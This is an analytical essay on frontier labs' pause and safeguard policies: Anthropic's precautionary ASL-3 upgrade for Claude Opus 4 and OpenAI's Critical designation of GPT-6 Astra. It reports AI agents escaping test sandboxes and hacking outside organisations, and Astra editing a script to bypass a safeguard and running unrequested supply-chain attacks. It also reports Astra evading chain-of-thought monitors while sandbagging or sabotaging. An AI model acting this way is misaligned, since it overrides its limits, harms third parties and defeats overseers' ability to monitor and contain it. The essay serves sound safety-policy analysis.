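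Another participant cited the Netherlands, which reportedly has about one-seventeenth of the US rate of fatal workplace accidents. The sceptic conceded that regulation could have larger effects than he had assumed, but he still expected these policies to cut the risk by a factor of only about 1.25.

Even a tenfold reduction may leave a lot of risk. Christiano thought it was fair to complain that a private company causing a 1% chance of extinction was not being "responsible". With the value of life used earlier, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 trillion, enough to justify a very long pause if the pause would remove that risk. Christiano and Karnofsky did not dispute that a global, well-enforced pause would be safer. They disagreed with the critics about whether anyone could achieve one and whether conditional policies would help or hinder the effort.

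Hubinger's case has weakened more since then than the safety argument behind it. In early 2025, a reviewer of his post wrote that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though policies under international regulation might be. The reviewer saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies soon. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of his plan. That is true, but without regulation the plan depends on each company enforcing its own pause.

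Karnofsky now thinks that companies should not promise to pause unilaterally. He does not believe any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and says that getting companies to do so was never a core goal. His main reason is that there may be a long "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. A lab that pauses during this period may appear to be raising a false alarm. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but thinks nobody can specify them well enough in advance.

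The critic who doubted the jailbreak defences regards this as a broken promise, and says Anthropic employees stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression, although its policy always allowed for revisions. The episode supports the critics' distrust of voluntary conditions, since a company that sets a condition for pausing can also remove it. But it does not make an immediate stop easier to achieve. OpenAI's suspended work on Astra and Anthropic's delayed training run suggest that labs will accept interruptions of weeks or months, which fall far short of the pause that either side wanted.

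### Whether to pause just below the threshold

A lab that can pause only once may want to do so as late as possible. Researchers can study problems in a more capable model that weaker ones don't have, and can use the model to help with the research. In Bostrom's models, the best strategy is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

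Vaniver doubted that a slightly stronger model would help much, and Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could still learn a huge amount from existing models.

Suppose a lab can pause for 12 months and a stronger model would make its safety researchers 1.3 times as productive (both figures are invented). If the lab pauses now, it gets 12 months of work at the present rate. If it takes one more fourfold step first, it gets the equivalent of 15.6 months, a gain of 3.6 months. But the step has a 10% chance of taking the model over the threshold, in which case the lab would begin its pause with a dangerous model on its servers.

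Vaniver's doubt looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because Anthropic's models do a large and growing share of the company's research. But Anthropic's published index covers all AI research and development, including work that makes models more capable, so it doesn't measure how much faster the safety research goes.

A model close to the threshold may also cross it during a long pause. Anthropic roughly estimated that better prompts, tools and fine-tuning increase effective compute threefold each year. If that continues, a model at half the dangerous level when a one-year pause begins could cross the threshold before the pause ends, without another large training run. A lab that wants to pause that close to the threshold therefore needs the higher containment safeguards before the pause begins.

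## Anthropic's move to ASL-3 without proof of a crossing

Anthropic faced this decision in the first half of 2025. It started preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether its next model would need them. In May it released that model, Claude Opus 4, under the ASL-3 standard while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic focused on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics.

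### A warning from the previous model

In February 2025, Anthropic warned in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need ASL-3, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. Anthropic had tested six versions of the model from different stages of its development and gave its decision-makers the highest scores that any of them achieved. The results were complicated enough that the team running the tests and the team assigned to criticise them went through several rounds of revision.

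The forecast called the chance "substantial" without giving a number, so nobody can check how accurate it was. But in the previous section's worked example, any chance above 2.2% justified an early upgrade, and few people would call a chance that small substantial.

After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company did this because it wanted to be ready before the protections were required and expected to need practice to get them right. Anthropic therefore based the main decision on a forecast, though the tests of Opus 4 could still show that ASL-3 was mandatory or that it was not enough.

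### The uplift trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who do not. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

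According to Anthropic's threat analysis, the risk would stay acceptable if people with access to the model scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the control group. If they scored five times as high, the model would add significant risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
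| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Opus 4's result was below the lower bar, but Anthropic rightly considered it too close to rule out a crossing, given how small the trial was. The uplift has a standard error of roughly 0.5 if the ± figures are the spread between participants, and closer to 1.4 if they are the uncertainty of each average. In either case, the true value could easily be above 2.8.

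A change in grading could also have moved Opus 4's uplift past the 2.8 bar, since a rise of only 11% would have been enough. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong post, reported the earlier model's uplift as about 2.1. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, it was later scored at 1.53, a fall of 27%.

The trial could help to rule out a crossing, but it could hardly have confirmed one, because even perfect plans would have fallen short of the upper bar. The control group scored 25%, so perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also had an alternative upper bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, perfect plans would have reached only 0.75.

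Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, and Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than real work with materials and equipment. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that summer, novices with access to models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without access. However, Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers compared in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) that reported an uplift trial.

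### The other biology tests

Most of Anthropic's tests could only rule out a crossing. A low score suggested that the model lacked a necessary skill, while a high score meant that more investigation was needed. The exceptions were two long virology tasks, developed with outside specialists, in which the model had to plan a complex process from start to finish. On these tasks, a score below 50% would rule out the ability, and a score above 80% would count as evidence of it.

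| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the bar | Above the bar |
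| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

Opus 4's 83% on the first virology task is the strongest evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the results on the two tasks increased its concern, but did not treat them as proof. That is defensible, because the threshold covers the whole route to a weapon and the model could be good at one part while failing at others. After questioning the models over three days, Deloitte's biosecurity staff found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

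Anthropic learned less from the other tests. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18, but Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. The test with image questions was already saturated, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts on it. Saturation is a common problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* charts public multiple-choice tests and shows models quickly overtaking the experts on most of them.

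### Why one model moved up and the other did not

Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so its policy required ASL-3. The company then had to check that ASL-3 was enough, and concluded that the model was well short of the next threshold, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

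Anthropic had foreseen this outcome. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, it warned that there may be a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk. Supporters of the decision thought that because the risk is catastrophic, a lab that may need the safeguards soon should have them now.

The decision to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 is harder to defend. Neither of the model's virology scores was below the 50% that would have ruled out the ability. Anthropic pointed out that both were below the 80% bar, but under its own rules a score in between called for further evaluation. Anthropic relied instead on the lower uplift and on Deloitte's view that the model performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The uplift trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic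 planned more tests but did not expect them to change the decision.

Sonnet 4 may well have been safe at ASL-2. But a lab that has to rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold should need more evidence than a score below the level that would confirm a crossing.

### What the ASL-3 safeguards cover

The main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material in real time. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

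Slower, more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays people who report serious jailbreaks, hires firms to watch forums and black markets for new ones, and exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company interpreted its promise to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, rather than blocking every one. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a subject, because it thought an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic admits that its safeguards offer less protection if an attacker needs only a few answers or takes an approach it hasn't focused on.

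Anthropic tested an earlier set of classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33, well above the ten hours that Karnofsky's critic guessed would break any model. But the classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller and Anthropic had set a lower target for false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat. The challenge also tested chemical questions, while the released classifiers covered biology.

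Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for containment. An employee who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and access expires after a limited time. Company computers run only approved software. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that Anthropic expected the standard to require.

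The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second (both figures are invented), a thief would need about 23 days to copy them over the network, and the steady outgoing traffic might reveal the theft. Anthropic described its limits at launch as preliminary. It expected that stealing the weights unnoticed would eventually become very difficult, even for someone who had broken deep into its systems.

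Anthropic's ASL-3 security does not cover attacks by state programmes that target the company specifically, or by about ten other groups with state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model weights.

### Whether the crossing took place inside an ASL-3 lab

Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards when customers first used it. Vaniver's argument also concerns the weeks and months before that, when the weights already existed.

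| Safeguard | Before the launch | At the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Outside testers attacked them in a trial on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Active for ordinary customers of Opus 4 |
| Security controls | In preparation by February 2025, with an outside audit of the early design | Judged by Anthropic to meet the ASL-3 standard |
| Limits on outgoing data | No published starting date | Active in a preliminary form |

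Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May, still required all its models to meet at least the ASL-2 standard. Opus 4 launched about a week later, so it must have been finished or nearly finished by 14 May. A company cannot install 100 security controls in a week, so many of them were probably already working by that date. But the activation report gives no date for when they began protecting models in training.

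Before the launch, Anthropic had also let outside contractors in the uplift trial use a version of the model with no safeguards. The policy allowed this kind of testing. It required access controls and monitoring for internal use and trusted users, but not the full set of public safeguards.

If Opus 4 did cross the threshold, it did so while Anthropic was moving to ASL-3 and may have completed only part of the move. The model could have been without full ASL-3 safeguards for several weeks, or not at all. Any gap was almost certainly shorter than it would have been if Anthropic had waited for the test results before starting work.

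### The standard changed just before the launch

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same revision of 14 May. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all sophisticated insiders. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

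Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. This is a fair argument about likelihood, but one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, and the revised standard excludes the people best placed to do so.

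Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard as it stood in late May, but the standard had changed that month, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the launch that Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the promise had also covered the warning tests, which the current policy did not spell out.

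Anthropic had disclosed the change in March, as a reader of the article pointed out, though it was easy to miss in the changelog at the end of version 2.1. Anthropic explained there that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The lack of fixed tests mattered because Anthropic still had to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4. One test, which had no pass mark, asked unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Its designers thought human experts would score about 10%. Opus 4 scored 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 41%, so Anthropic took the small difference as weak evidence against a big advance. It recognised that comparing each model only with the last one can hide a gradual crossing. It had better evidence from two other sources. Both models scored clearly below the bar on four of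 six computational biology tasks, and an outside expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found it about as capable as its predecessor.

### Moving a model back down

Anthropic called the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 "precautionary" and "provisional". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded less tentative when he told TIME, in remarks that Obsolete quotes, that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Formally, Anthropic had only failed to rule out a crossing, but a reader could reasonably have thought it had declared one.

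The ASL-3 label was provisional. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

A lab can also move a model to a lower safety level because conditions outside the model have changed. Vaniver wanted a fixed baseline, so that leaked information could not weaken the standard, and by May 2025 Anthropic had adopted something close to one. Version 2.2 of its policy considers attackers with money and up to a year but no expertise, and compares what they could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

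Under this rule, a dangerous fact that leaks in 2026 does not lower a model's level. Better defences could still lower it, because they would reduce what an attacker achieves even with the model's help.

Anthropic conceded that a fixed baseline is harder to test against than to define. The control group in the uplift trial used the internet as it was at the time of the trial, which may have been more helpful than the internet of 2023. If the group would have averaged 22% instead of 25% with 2023 resources, Opus 4's uplift would have been about 2.9, above the lower bar.

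A lab that moves a model to a lower safeguard level can switch a classifier back on if a later test shows it is needed, but it cannot undo the theft of the model's weights. It should therefore require stronger evidence before relaxing security against theft than before switching off a classifier.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a final verdict on whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers a later update to the model, begins its biology section with tests to rule out ASL-4 and adds some automated tests for ASL-3. The question lost much of its practical importance as newer models arrived, because each gave the company a new reason to keep the safeguards. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which were originally provisional.

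### The next weapons threshold in 2026

Anthropic now calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns amateurs making known types of weapon, and CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams making novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 under CB-1 without waiting for proof that the model had the relevant ability, much as it moved to ASL-3 in 2025 without such proof.

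The uncertainty is now about CB-2. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because the threshold requires help with novel weapons, so a model could save an expert team months of work on a known pathogen and still be below it.

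Whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. In May 2025, the equivalent threshold covered substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Its examples were designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes and dramatically lowering technical barriers. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have crossed that threshold without designing anything new, depending on how much help counts as substantial.

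The judgement on Mythos 5 also weakens a premise of ASL-3 security. Anthropic's 2025 standard did not try to stop the best-equipped attackers from stealing its models, because Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the models would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. If Mythos 5 can significantly help such attackers, that reason no longer applies to it, and it needs protection from them too.

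## OpenAI's Critical-level model and the risks of testing inside a lab

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 depended mostly on what other people might do with the model. In 2026 OpenAI also faced the danger that a model very good at breaking into computers could do damage from inside the lab, before any customer had used it. OpenAI's Astra was the first model the company placed at Critical, the top level of its framework.

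### What High and Critical require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it passes either of two tests:

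- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end.

A model that OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity needs security controls during development, protection against misuse before release, and protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI says it has the last requirement because a model that could act by itself for long periods and get around sandboxes and monitoring might leave the company unable to track other risks.

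At the Critical level, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Alignment Forum post called this rule circular. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical-level model and expected to update the framework before it had one, but it had not done so when Astra arrived.

OpenAI had already treated models as High twice without proof that they had reached that level. In July 2025 it did so in biology for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and in February 2026 it did so in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had prepared for both steps. Before the second, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. This is very close to Vaniver's suggestion of presuming the higher level. OpenAI does not seem to have presumed Critical in the same way until August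 2026.

### From the first warning to the release

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face and begins to tighten its research systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and halts work on the model that does not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
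| 28 August | The largest run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra, with limits on its strongest cyber abilities |

The warning of 7 August followed a few days of tests and some expert assessments. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before and published it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The new rules called for isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI also began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. It activated these safeguards quickly and as a precaution, 25 days before it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

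The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It applied to OpenAI's latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI later said the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. It kept the largest run on hold for longer than two weeks and restarted it after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but some smaller experiments remained on hold.

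By 1 September OpenAI had better evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests it then broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, also reports a sharp increase in cyber capability.

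At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to adjust the safeguards after launch, so it had to correct their errors while customers were using a Critical model. This is one drawback of upgrading safeguards late.

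### The standard in force when Astra crossed

OpenAI does not seem to have published how much of Astra's training came before the stricter controls, but the dates narrow it down. The release began only 27 days after the first warning and did not depend on the large runs OpenAI had held back. If the two-week pause began soon after 20 July, it took up most of the time between the discovery of the Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra. In that case, the version OpenAI tested in early August must have been largely complete before the company began to tighten its systems.

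A related model existed by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal model from Astra's family took part in unauthorised activity against OpenAI's systems during a test in July. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, dates this to 19 July and points out that the model was not the version OpenAI meant to release. Nobody outside the company knows whether that model would have met the Critical threshold.

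Astra therefore almost certainly crossed the Critical threshold while OpenAI was working at its High standard, perhaps with a few improvements from late July. If so, OpenAI overshot the threshold. Some doubt remains because part of Astra's training continued under the new rules in August, and the released version may be more capable than the one that first caused concern.

The length of the exposure is uncertain. If Astra had crossed the threshold by the early August tests and the safeguards were complete on 1 September, the exposure lasted at least 25 days. It was shorter if OpenAI secured the weights earlier in August, and longer if Astra crossed the threshold in July.

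The halt on 7 August, like any pause, did little to prevent theft. But a pause immediately removes most of the danger of escape, because a model can only break out of its environment while it is running. For escape, upgrading safeguards late is therefore less harmful than the earlier calculation of exposure to theft suggests. A pause only helps if the lab notices the danger in time, and OpenAI failed to do so in July.

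OpenAI never visibly applied its rule about halting development as written. Between 7 August and 1 September it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and it stopped only the work that fell short of its new rules. It restarted its largest run four days before the finding. When it declared Astra Critical, it also declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The framework also asks for extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and the company's actions in August fit that rule. But outsiders still had no published Critical standard to compare those actions with.

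### The evidence for the new safeguards

OpenAI had to protect against both people misusing Astra and harmful actions by Astra itself. On misuse, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model did not refuse the remaining 8.5%, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on extra restrictions for accounts it considers risky.

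OpenAI tested Astra's own behaviour using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. It placed tempting targets nearby to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, although it may not carry over to other situations. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* to explain how its alignment tests related to training, and added that observing no failures does not prove that a model is reliable everywhere. OpenAI also listed the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation.

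A larger simulation used tasks from the company's own coding work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the security vendor Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra altered a script to get past a safeguard. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags, so a lab that runs agents on that scale cannot depend on their good behaviour alone.

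OpenAI's second line of defence is monitoring. Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its strongest models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, leaving some training and other tool use unmonitored. It now monitors every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. From 7 August, it extended this to all of Astra's tool use.

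The system first checks signals inside the model as it writes, then passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the most serious kind of alert goes off and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. Whoever wants to continue therefore bears the burden of proof, as does a lab that has to rule out that its model has crossed a danger threshold.

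OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This is one of the few published figures for the cost of a higher standard, but it excludes delays and engineering time, which may well have cost more.

This defence has a serious weakness. The monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and OpenAI found Astra's harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI did not find that Astra usually behaves like this without instructions.

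### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

On 28 September the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The whole environment was simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

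This result seems at odds with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model so far. Part of the difference may come from ability, because a run counts only if the model completes the attack. A more skilled model will score higher even if it is no more inclined to try. The two organisations also tested the model in different situations, and OpenAI designed its test around an incident it already understood. AISI's result is the better guide to how Astra might behave in a situation OpenAI had not anticipated.

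The result is a poor guide to what Astra's customers will experience. They use a version with classifiers and monitoring, which may stop an attack the model has begun. A rate from one simulation also cannot be applied to ordinary work, where a model seldom has the same opportunity or reason to attack anything. But the result is relevant to a lab's own research, because the lab has to run new models without some of those protections.

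### Models that reached real systems

Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that by early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had broken into real systems at other companies. A model under test at Google later also reached outside systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the Anthropic cases to tests the company had set up wrongly.

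AISI had a similar incident. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute describes running a challenge 122 times in July with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

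In its tests, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, so no model had to escape. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised by the open access but thought the attacks were entirely to be expected under those conditions. AISI urged caution in interpreting the result and has since changed the security of its tests.

OpenAI's incident was the most serious one for which a detailed account exists. An internal research model drove most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had designated neither of the two models involved as Critical, and it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. If models below Critical can leave a lab's test environment and break into another company, then a policy that requires the strictest containment only at Critical requires it too late.

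### Reduced safeguards and failed containment

OpenAI stresses that the models in the Hugging Face incident were working under test conditions. They lacked the usual instructions, the automatic review of risky actions, and the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have. Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

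The claim is plausible, and if it is true, the incident is weak evidence about how safe the released product was. But it rests on OpenAI's own tests, which it ran when it already knew what to look for. OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the contents of its technical report, where it says that those safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Detection would have prevented the attack only if something had then stopped the model in time.

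The reduced safeguards were also deliberate. To learn what a model can do, a lab has to remove the filters and refusals that would hide its abilities. Good elicitation therefore removes the deployment safeguards just when the model may be newly dangerous, leaving the lab with containment safeguards, any monitoring it runs, and the judgment of its staff. OpenAI had intended all of these to be working, but they failed.

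OpenAI's safeguards for internal testing failed repeatedly over several weeks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cyber evaluation, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, agents took down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for the response understood what the agents had been doing.

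Agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity 11 days later, on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. The LessWrong critic argues that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because agents had also attacked the company's own systems, and might otherwise not have noticed. He considers the ignored warnings the worst failure. A stronger sandbox would have helped, but a lab also needs staff who treat an escape as a reason to stop.

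METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings and of the 19 July events involving the model related to Astra.

Misbehaviour has also occurred outside tests with reduced safeguards. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI restored access to a model that had taken misaligned actions in internal use. The company replayed a small set of the situations with new controls, which caught far more of the actions than before.

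These cases partly support Vaniver's argument that a crossing is safer in a lab that already has the higher safeguards. They show how much harm weak containment can allow, which is a reason to upgrade early. But they also show that a safety level may protect against the wrong danger. Anthropic had been running ASL-3 security since 2025, but it designed that standard mainly to stop thieves from copying the weights. The standard did not prevent Anthropic's own models from reaching outside systems in badly configured tests.

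On the day of the first Astra warning, Constantin (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and that OpenAI would rely even more on the same containment for a model near the Critical line. OpenAI's next incident tested whether the company had fixed that containment.

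### The September pause

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident. It then paused training and internal use of its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments to find the remaining weaknesses.

The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The company did not disclose the restart until 23 October.

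OpenAI responded much better than it had in July. The model gained less access, and OpenAI reacted sooner and stopped far more of its work. Stricter rules and more alert staff probably both helped.

During the pause, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. These weaknesses let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed. But it had already judged on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and had restarted its largest training run under what it called new safety and security requirements.

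In August OpenAI had also said it was designing its network controls so that a single compromised system would not be enough to give a model internet access. It had only started to introduce those controls, so the September model may have been in an environment without them. Either way, OpenAI had resumed large-scale training before it found the weaknesses.

After the pause, OpenAI concluded only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route might still exist, and because OpenAI expects its models to keep improving, its next model may be able to exploit that route easily.

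The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers METR and Redwood had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

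Outside access of this kind is still new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. For it, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Before a model next crosses a danger threshold, a regular review like this could check whether the company's containment works. That would be more useful than an investigation that begins after a break-in and covers one week of it.

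### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

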